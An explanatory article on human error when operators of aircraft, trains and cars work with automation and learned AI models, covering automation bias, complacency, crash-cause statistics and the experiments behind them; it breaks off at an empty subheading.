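# Human error in the use of automation and AI in aircraft, trains and cars

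## Human error and the path from machine output to human action

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person used to do. An autopilot holds an airliner's height and heading, a protection system brakes a train that has passed a red signal, and many cars keep their own distance from the vehicle ahead. A person usually stays on as pilot, driver, train driver or remote supervisor, and researchers call this person the operator. Operators who used to look out of the window or at a gauge now also act on what a machine displays, recommends or leaves off the screen. Errors can occur at any point between the machine's first measurement and the operator's use of the controls.

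Some automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as sounding an alarm when airspeed falls below a set value. Other automation contains a learned model, which is software that gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, engineers might train a model on a large collection of photographs of road signs, each labelled with its correct reading. They do not write down how the model distinguishes a 50 from an 80, and usually nobody can tell by inspecting the finished model. The term "AI" refers to many kinds of software, but learned models are the kind that matters most for vehicles.

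Much of the evidence about operators' errors comes from rule-based automation. It is still relevant to learned models, because operators do much the same job with both, using a few symbols to judge a process they cannot see. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a US expert committee wrote largely with military operations in mind, cites some thirty years of research on what helps people follow events when a machine shares the work. The factors include the display, the division of tasks between person and machine, the operator's trust, and the operator's mental model, meaning a working idea of how the system behaves. The committee expects all of these to matter for AI too, but it also asks for new studies of learning systems as well as static ones. Older findings are a good guide to what people do with a machine that is mostly right, but a poorer guide to when the machine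 will be wrong, since a learned model can fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person.

### The stages a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In a car that follows speed limits, for example, a camera collects images, software works out that a sign reads 50, the cruise control selects 50 as its target, and the motor and brakes bring the car to that speed. A manufacturer can stop after any stage. If the car only displays the limit, the driver still chooses a speed and holds it. If the car adopts the limit by itself, the driver's remaining job is to notice when the car should not have adopted it.

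That remaining job is easy to overlook, and it is why Parasuraman and his co-authors insisted that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. For example, a driver whose car reads road signs and displays them now has to check the display, and can only do that by reading the signs.

Machines can also take over a stage to different degrees. Russell, Moskowitz and Raglin (2017, in *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Lawless, Mittu and colleagues) reprint the ten-level scale that goes with the model. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. At level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. A car that waits for the driver to confirm a new speed limit is at level 5, and one that slows down and then tells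 the driver is at level 7. According to Russell and colleagues, serious worries about trust and ethics start above level 6, at least in complex situations, because the person can no longer redirect the machine before it acts.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing, such as this one, may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in practice. This criticism concerns the model as a theory of behaviour. The model is still useful for describing which part of a job a machine has taken over, and researchers now apply it to machine learning. *Impacts of machine learning on work* uses the four stages to break down information-processing jobs, and *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of tools that check patients' medicine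 lists, uses them to classify what each tool does.

### Information with a machine in between

The chapter by Russell and colleagues, who worked at US Army and Navy research laboratories, is about human information interaction: how and why people find and use information to decide, plan, learn or solve problems. The older field of human-computer interaction also covers the device, including its screens, buttons and menus. The information can fail even when the device works, as when a driver can easily read the speed-limit symbol and reach the button beside it but misunderstands what the number means.

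Russell and colleagues treat this as a separate subject partly because the amount of information, in the engineer's sense, is a poor guide to its effect on a person. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory measures messages in bits, the number of yes-or-no distinctions they carry. Russell and colleagues recall Paul Revere's ride in the American Revolution, when a single bit was enough to tell the colonists that the British were coming. Its value depended on what the colonists already knew. They also separate simple information, where one item leads by one path to a right answer, from complex information, where several paths exist, nobody knows whether the facts are complete, or history matters. A speed limit is simple on an empty motorway, but drivers need context to use it when there are also road works, a limit that applies only at night and a sign meant for the exit lane.

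The chapter argues that we should expect AI to stand between people and information because there is too much information for people to go through themselves. They hand the searching and sorting to software, which acts as their proxy. The software processes the information and people work from its output, which is itself information that someone has to interpret. The chapter calls this loop recursive and suggests that it can reduce errors or amplify them.

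They lean towards the view that a proxy amplifies error, because errors tend to arise where components of a system meet and a proxy adds meeting points. It also handles far more items than a person would. They predict that the extra errors will mostly be latent. The term comes from the psychologist James Reason, who contrasted active errors, which the people at the controls make, with latent errors, which lie far from the controls in time or place and do harm only when certain conditions coincide. A sign reader whose training pictures included no muddy signs has a latent error from the day of its release, though it may be in use for months before a muddy sign appears.

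The chapter draws on existing literature and reports no experiment or count of errors, and its claim that total error will rise needs a premise that it does not supply. If a machine reads a hundred signs for every one that a driver used to notice, it may make more mistakes than the driver did and still leave the driver better informed. Russell and colleagues partly concede this when they write that AI may reduce human errors, though it may only move the source of error into the system. The prediction about latent errors is more convincing, because a flaw in a sign reader is present in every car that runs the same software, while a driver's bad habit affects only one car. A learned model also has no written rule for investigators to inspect.

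### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason also gave the field its most familiar classification of errors. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reviews it along with some sixty years of other work on the subject. In a slip, the person intends the right action but does another, such as switching on the indicator instead of the wipers. In a lapse, the person forgets part of the plan. Slips and lapses occur in skilled, half-automatic action and usually involve attention. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. The person may have applied a good rule in the wrong place, applied a bad rule, or reasoned from an incomplete understanding. Reason put violations, in which someone deliberately departs from the rules, in a separate category.

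Distinguishing slips from mistakes matters because they have different remedies. Telling people the correct procedure does not prevent slips, because they already knew it, but changing the shape or position of a control may help. If a driver makes a mistake because the dashboard showed a false number, the remedy is to show a more accurate number or give the driver a reason to doubt the false one.

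Russell and colleagues wanted classes of error that would also fit software. They begin with Donald Norman's distinction between mistakes and slips and add a scheme by Giuseppe Primiero, in which a mistake is a fault in how someone described or structured the problem, a failure is a fault in the procedure for solving it, and a slip is a loss of efficiency or performance. Their example is an office program that arranges meetings. A gap in its record of people's calendars is a mistake. The gap may lead to a failure, where the meeting misses its purpose because a key person is absent, or to a slip, where the meeting achieves less than it should and needs a follow-up. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap, since a program that slows down enough will stop. The word "slip" can also mislead, because Reason uses it for a person's action that doesn't go as intended, while Primiero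 uses it for a program that runs worse than it should.

### One speed limit from the road to the pedal

Researchers mostly use the concept of situation awareness to study how people take in and interpret information. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving things in the environment, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A later analysis by Endsley found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. The National Academies committee adds that people working with AI also need to be aware of the machine, including its current performance, what it is likely to do next and what information it has.

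In an invented case, road works have cut the limit on a fast road from 80 to 50 kilometres an hour. An approaching car has a camera, a learned model that reads signs, a dashboard display, and a cruise control that offers to adopt whatever limit the model reads. The driver accepts by pressing a button.

1. The world. The road crew has put up a sign reading 50, and passing lorries have thrown mud across the five. Errors can start here, before any machine takes part: crews also leave signs standing after the work is over.
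2. The sensor. Low sun bleaches the camera's image. On another day a van might hide the sign, and the camera would record nothing at all.
3. The machine's inference. The model classifies the muddy 50 as an 80. It could also have read a sign correctly and assigned it to the wrong lane.
4. The display. The dashboard shows 80 in the same crisp symbol that it uses for a clean sign in good light, so whatever uncertainty the model had is gone. Displays can also lag, or keep an old limit after the camera has missed a new one.
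5. Perception. The driver glances down and sees 80, which is what the display shows. Other drivers might misread it, or never look. This is Endsley's first level, and it covers the road too: a driver who is looking at the dashboard may miss the real sign.
6. Understanding. The driver takes 80 to be the legal limit, when it is only a model's reading of a dirty sign. That is a failure at the second level. The third level fails with it, because the driver does not foresee that the car will gain speed just as the lanes narrow. Someone who took the number for the speed the car was already holding would be open to a mode error, an action that suits a different state of the machine.
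7. The decision. The driver chooses to accept 80. In Reason's terms this is a mistake, a sound plan on a false premise. If the driver had seen the traffic cones and let the display outweigh them, researchers would speak of automation bias.
8. The act. The driver presses the button and the car accelerates. A driver who had understood everything could still go wrong here, by pressing "accept" when reaching for "decline" (a slip), or by planning to slow down after the next lorry and forgetting (a lapse).

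After the model's misreading, every step in the main story worked normally. The display showed what it received, the driver read it correctly, and the button worked. A police officer at the roadside would record a driver doing 80 in a 50 zone, and the record would look the same if the driver had pressed the wrong button, forgotten to slow down or never looked up. The driver could also have learned the correct limit by looking through the windscreen, without relying on the camera, the model or the display. Much research on automation examines whether people keep checking for themselves once the automation has proved reliable.

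### Error as a cause and error as a symptom

Police records of that kind are a source for a well-known statistic, the share of accidents due to human failure. Read and colleagues report that people who work in safety commonly put it at between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the industry. For roads the usual figure is 94 per cent. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, stated on a web page about the safety potential of automated vehicles that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". The figure seems to imply that removing the driver would prevent most crashes, which is the argument for automating.

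The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and weighted the sample to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, which was often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94 per cent of cases and to the vehicle and the environment in 2 per cent each, with the rest unknown. Of the drivers' critical reasons, 41 per cent were recognition errors, such as inattention, and 33 per cent were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions.

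The same document states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". A crash may have several causes, such as a worn tyre, a badly drained bend and a driver going slightly too fast, but the form has room for only one entry. This is usually the last link in the chain of events, so it will tend to be a driver error. The vehicle's share is also doubtful because the researchers made no detailed inspections and inferred faults mainly from what they could see from outside, so they were more likely to count worn tyres than faults inside the machinery.

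Other studies reached similar totals using different criteria. Stanford CIS (2013), a survey of the sources of such figures, lists a 1980 British study that named road users' error or impairment as the main contributory factor in 95 per cent of crashes, and a 2001 US study that found driver behaviour "caused or contributed to" 99 per cent. An older US investigation, the Tri-Level study, used an even looser test. According to its co-author Shinar, quoted by Visual Expert, it identified behaviour that would have prevented the accident had it been different. Nearly every crash of a car with a driver meets that test. Many crashes would also meet it for the road, since a barrier or a wider verge would have prevented them, so the test alone does not show that drivers cause most crashes or should be removed.

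Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency, pressed NHTSA to drop the statistic. She told Streetsblog in *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that her investigators look at the road user, the vehicle, the road, the surroundings and the regulator's oversight, and base their recommendations on all of them.

Even a perfect count of driver errors in crashes would be weak evidence for automation, because it leaves out the times a driver noticed a child behind a parked car or corrected a slip before it mattered. Read and colleagues cite an observation from the 1970s that skilled operators are effective more because they correct errors than because they avoid them. Replacing the operator with a machine removes those corrections along with the operator's errors, and it introduces machine errors, which a survey of human drivers cannot include.

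*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) used the same crash survey to test how far the inference holds. It assumed that automated vehicles would perceive better than people and could never be drunk or asleep. On those assumptions, they would prevent the 23 per cent of crashes that involved only perception errors and another 10 per cent that involved an incapacitated driver, but the other 67 per cent could remain. Many of those involved poor planning or decisions, such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres, and others involved misjudging what another road user would do or handling the vehicle badly. The assumptions were generous. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, an account of the study by the researchers' own institute, IIHS, describes a future in which every vehicle drives itself, and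 notes that preventing even the first third would take sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never malfunctioned. The 67 per cent figure, however, assumes that designers let vehicles repeat human choices, and a vehicle that always kept to a suitable speed would prevent some of those crashes too. The safety benefit therefore depends on design choices that the 94 per cent figure does not account for.

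Driver error is still real, and treating it as a cause has practical uses. Read and colleagues list several, although they would like their profession to move beyond the idea. The idea is easy to understand, and it separates unintended acts from deliberate violations, which may spare some people unjust blame. Lists of error types have helped investigators learn from near misses and helped designers build equipment that tolerates mistakes. A cause in the everyday sense is also a place to intervene. If drivers fall asleep, something that keeps them awake or stops the car will save lives, even if the road also has faults.

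The case for treating error as a symptom goes back to the Second World War. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory and studied the B-17 bomber, which had an unusually high number of crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, and pilots used them one after the other at the busiest moment of the flight. Pilots who meant to retract the flaps were retracting the wheels. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear control and a wedge shape to the flap control. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones reported that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, said they sometimes made errors with cockpit controls. The errors depended on the design of the cockpit rather than the carelessness of the pilot, and they virtually disappeared after designers changed the controls.

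Safety researchers have since extended the point from cockpits to organisations. Sidney Dekker argues that human error itself needs explaining and cannot serve as an explanation. Read and colleagues favour a systems view, in which managers, designers and regulators make the same sort of trade-offs as the person at the controls, between cost and quality or speed and safety, and an accident can happen while everyone is working normally. Investigations still tend to stop at the last person to touch the machine, because that person is easy to find and any departure from the written rules is easy to see, while a budget decision made five years earlier may have left little trace.

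The wider view also has drawbacks. An account that covers everything from the car's pedals to the government ministry gives an engineer little help in choosing between two dashboards. Read and colleagues accept that narrower methods, which look at a person and a task in context, can suit that kind of comparison. In the invented case, the driver did press the button, and a more watchful driver would have seen the cones. One such press might justify talking to the driver. But if hundreds of drivers do the same in cars with the same sign reader, retraining them all is a slow way to deal with a model that cannot read a muddy five on a sign.

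## Following wrong advice and missing what the machine did not report

The driver in the invented case accepted a limit of 80 because the dashboard showed 80, although the traffic cones and the real sign were visible. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as this driver did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. The driver would make an omission error if the car normally chimed when the limit dropped, but its camera missed the new sign and the driver carried on at 80 because there was no chime.

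Both terms apply only when the person had another way to find out that the machine had failed, such as a second gauge or a view of the road. A pilot who follows a false reading shown on every instrument has not made an error of this kind. Experimenters testing for automation bias therefore need to give people a second source of information that contradicts the machine.

### How the two errors arise

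Operators often receive advice before they have formed their own view. They then tend to look for a reason to reject the advice, which is a narrower task than working out the answer from scratch. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews research on people who analyse data with AI support. It reports that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming a hypothesis. People who form their own view first tend to use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately.

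Checking also takes more effort than pressing a button to accept. To check the 80, the driver has to find the sign, which may already be behind the car, and decide which lane it was for. Most checks will only confirm what the display showed, so they can feel like wasted work. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who ran several of the founding experiments, said in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that people like to take shortcuts. She and her colleagues also drew on research about groups, which found that people work less hard when they share a task. People may treat the computer as a teammate and feel less responsible for the result, or they may defer to it as an authority that knows more than they do.

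If a monitoring system usually reports problems, its operators come to take the absence of a report as a sign that all is well. They can then make omission errors, missing problems that the system failed to detect, because the screen looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. A wrong instruction gives the operator something specific to check and a moment to check it, but an unreported problem gives no such cue, so the operator can only catch it by scanning the instruments all the time. This makes omission errors hard to separate from automation complacency, the gradual decline in checking that often follows when a machine proves reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, explains them together as effects of how people divide their attention.

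### The first experiments

In 1999 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students at a desktop simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong.

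Each student faced 100 events, spread over eight trials of about eight minutes. The aid was right on 88 of them. It gave no message on six, so students could make omission errors. On the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so students could make commission errors.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Only one of them followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six. Skitka's discussion also gives 65 per cent as the group's accuracy on the unannounced events, but this seems to be a mistake, since missing 2.44 of six means an accuracy of 59 per cent.

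The students underestimated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain these errors. They estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both its announcements and its instructions. Those who agreed that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. The students with the aid did not put the effort they saved into other work. Their tracking was no better than the other group's, and they found the session just as difficult.

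Even so, students who had the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, because it helped them on the many occasions when it was right. This score gives every event the same weight, but in an aircraft a missed engine fire matters far more than a late radio call. Whether such an aid makes flying safer therefore depends on which errors it removes and which it adds.

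Results from pilots are more informative than results from students, who risk nothing by being wrong in a laboratory. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a study by other researchers, 75 per cent of crews with an automatic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with a paper checklist.

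In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making people accountable for their decisions would reduce errors. Professional pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable.

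### Whether people look at the other evidence

The students who followed wrong instructions may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the aid anyway. This matters for design because a more prominent gauge would help people who had not looked but might do little for those who had.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that presented both sources of information together. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, and was told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source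 was more reliable, although some leaned towards the computer throughout and others towards the gauges. Two more scenarios, about a car with engine trouble and a nuclear reactor, also showed no general preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not check, and less because they check and dismiss what they find. The scenarios support this, but they were much easier than the simulator because the students had no joystick to operate and the text stated the contradiction explicitly. In a cockpit, someone can glance at a gauge without noticing that it conflicts with the warning.

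In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to side with whichever source recommended acting, especially when acting was safe or doing nothing was dangerous. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were always to act, while the gauges usually showed that no action, or a different one, was needed. Some of the 65 per cent may therefore reflect a preference for action rather than a bias towards the computer.

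### Two-person crews

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. To test whether a second person reduces automation bias, Skitka had 48 students use the simulator alone and another 96 use it in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. All the students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

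Adding a second person did not help. Across individuals and pairs, crews missed an average of 1.85 out of six events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 out of six wrong instructions (54 per cent), with no significant difference between individuals and pairs on either measure. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The pairs' miss rate was much higher than that, which suggests that their errors were not independent. Both members could see the same message, or the same lack of one, and each could leave the checking to the other.

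The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who were taught that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who were taught that they must check it followed 3.31, but the difference was not significant. A third group, who learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect on either kind of error.

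Unlike two students who have just met, airline pilots train to cross-check each other, and a co-pilot would not normally be doing arithmetic. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study at NASA in which professional two-pilot crews also showed automation bias, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. There is therefore good evidence that a second person does not remove the problem, but weaker evidence on whether a well-trained one reduces it.

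### When a person and a machine do worse than the machine alone

Companies and regulators often keep a person in charge of a machine on the assumption that the person will catch its errors. Simple arithmetic shows how good the person has to be. Suppose that an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and that people accept 98 per cent of its right answers and catch 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Assume too that they replace each wrong answer they catch with the right one, and each right answer they reject with a wrong one. The pair's accuracy is then

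0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.931 + 0.015 = 0.946

or 94.6 per cent, slightly worse than the aid alone. If people caught 80 per cent of the wrong answers, the second term would rise to 0.040 and the pair would reach 97.1 per cent. The break-even point is 38 per cent. Below that, the good answers that people throw away outnumber the bad ones that they correct.

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. If an aid is right 99 per cent of the time, a person who catches every wrong answer but also rejects 2 per cent of the right ones would lower the overall accuracy to 98.0 per cent.

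Skitka's students who had an automated aid responded correctly to about 94 per cent of the events on which it was right and 47 per cent of those on which it was wrong, or 88.7 per cent overall. They would have scored 88 per cent by always obeying it. They did better than the students who had no aid, so a person using an aid can outperform an unaided person while adding almost nothing to the aid's own accuracy.

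### Tests with AI advice

In the early experiments, researchers planned the messages that the aid displayed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working trained model whose errors were not planned. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they did the same images again with the model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

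The second round produced 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one type of DNA test. In 38 cases, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the model. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a right estimate after seeing a right one from the model. On this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, but the average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross the threshold, as when the true figure is 27 per cent and an expert moves from 45 to 24.

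The experts' final estimates lay roughly midway between their own earlier figure and the model's. Under time pressure from a countdown, they moved further towards the model. The countdown also made harmful changes larger, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but not more frequent. Giving half the weight to independent advice is often sensible, so the shift alone is not evidence of bias. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the model when it was wrong, though by less. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, and some answers near the threshold would probably have changed anyway, so the 7 per cent may include some ordinary inconsistency.

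*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the experimenters attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to determine the correct answer.

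In those rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated shares are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The pathologists' 7 per cent is also a share of all their aided estimates. Neither that figure nor the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are directly comparable with the 65 per cent for Skitka's students, which is a share of wrong instructions only.

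Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the public. But the groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52 per cent, about what they would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but the experiment cannot show that training caused it.

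Participants in this experiment also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Drivers and pilots usually see the machine's output first, so the results may understate how often people would follow wrong advice in a vehicle.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a broad expert assessment of AI risks, concludes that early evidence suggests reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias.

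### Experts, realistic tasks and good advice refused

A fair objection to much of this research is that the participants had little reason to care about the answers. Ziadeh and Knoche looked at studies of AI support for data analysis and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of those with such evidence used paid online workers, who often want to finish quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise, but on work that was not part of their jobs. Three studies gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker bias, and the four that found none had also used experts on tasks that suited them. (These subtotals come to ten studies with bias, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

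This is good evidence that the size of the effect depends on the participants and the task, but weaker evidence that expertise protects people. Most of the studies that found bias also involved predicting the future, which is harder than judging something already present, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the difference. Expertise also did not stop professional pilots from shutting down an engine because of a false warning. Pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the model, but the pathologists as a group still made some harmful changes.

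Drivers fit neither category well. They have far more at stake than an online worker, and most have driven for years, but few have any training in how their car's automation fails. They may also have only a second or two before the sign has gone past, whereas a pathologist can look at an image again.

People can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when there is good reason to think the machine is more accurate. This is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses the ship's combat system as a case in which bias against automation did harm. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that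 answer with a wrong one.

Aversion is hard to measure. The West Point experiment put it at 44 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45 per cent for the public, counting every trial in which the AI was right and the person did not change their answer. That seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The pathology experiment offers better evidence. Rosbach and colleagues observed that the experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the model was right.

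Weaker bias among experts is therefore not always a gain, since some may be rejecting good advice along with bad. In the worked example, people who caught 80 per cent of the aid's wrong answers and accepted 98 per cent of its right ones brought the combined accuracy of person and aid to 97.1 per cent. If they became more suspicious and accepted only 90 per cent of the right answers, combined accuracy would fall to 89.5 per cent, well below that of the aid on its own.

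## Why people stop checking a machine that usually works

Some trust in a reliable machine is sensible, but people who trust a machine tend to look at it less, which makes them less likely to notice when it goes wrong. Checking too little is called automation complacency, and researchers study it by having people supervise a process for minutes or hours while the machine is usually right. They study automation bias mainly through the decisions people make with a machine's advice.

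In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a company installs automatic control because it is more reliable or cheaper than the operator, yet then asks the same operator to make sure that it is working (summarised in Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024, *The ironies of ‘human factors’*).

### Where attention goes

People can look closely at only one thing at a time, so when a machine takes over one of several jobs, they give more attention to the others. Freeing up that attention is often the reason for installing the machine. Experiments in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) point to this explanation, which is less damning than complacency, a word that suggests smugness or laziness in everyday speech. The paper quotes a similar definition from the coding manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports, which describes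 complacency as self-satisfaction that may reduce vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

In one of these experiments, 24 young adults had three jobs on a computer screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four gauges for faults, and pumping fuel between tanks. For three groups of six, software took over one of the jobs for ten minutes at a time. People kept the target better centred while the software handled the gauges or the fuel, and they reacted faster to gauge faults while it handled the target or the fuel. The researchers also made the software drift or respond late now and then, and after the ten minutes were over they asked participants to report any lapses they had noticed. Participants reported 50 per cent of the lapses in tracking, 40 per cent of those in gauge monitoring and 25 per cent of those in fuel management, though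 they may have forgotten some by then. The results are still consistent with people shifting their attention to the manual jobs, which they did better, and supervising the automated one poorly.

### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. It reported two experiments with 40 people in total, and the 1992 report describes what appears to be the first in detail. The 24 participants in that experiment, aged 19 to 43, did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand throughout while software monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the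 participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed. For half of the participants, the software's reliability was constant. It detected 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 per cent) for some of them and nine (56.25 per cent) for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had an average of 45 missed faults to catch per person over the first 100 minutes, and differed only in whether the software's reliability varied.

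Parasuraman and his co-authors predicted that people would monitor software less well if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who keep meeting a device in the same form settle on an early view of it and stop reconsidering. In the first block of the experiment, the two groups detected failures about equally well. In all 11 later blocks, the group whose software varied in reliability did significantly better. After the fourth block, that group detected more than 80 per cent of failures, while the detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low.

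According to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a related 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also found low detection rates among people using software whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, and those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. Both rates are far below 80 per cent. It is surprising that the supposedly complacent people did better, and reviewers have interpreted the study in different ways.

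Whether the software missed two or seven faults in each block made no significant difference within the constant group. For the last 20 minutes of the first experiment, the researchers switched the automatic monitoring off. People who had worked with constant software then improved, but did not catch up with the others. The groups did not differ significantly on the joystick and fuel tasks, so there was no sign that better monitoring hurt performance on those tasks, although a small effect would be hard to detect with 12 people in each group.

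In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability was constant. This is strong evidence that faulty gauges or poor eyesight did not cause the first result. It also limits the conclusion, because constant reliability worsened monitoring only when people had other work to do.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), an experiment in simulated air traffic control, also suggests that automation affects where people look. Participants used a simple aid that highlighted aircraft at risk of conflict, together with more advanced automation that did more of the work. They were worse at detecting failures of the advanced automation when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on the highlights to direct their attention.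 Such an aid can help people catch another system's failure, but if both fail together it may leave them looking at the wrong aircraft. The experiment did not repeat the 1993 comparison of constant and varying reliability, so it supports the attention explanation more than the finding about software with constant reliability.

### How uneventful use reduces later checking

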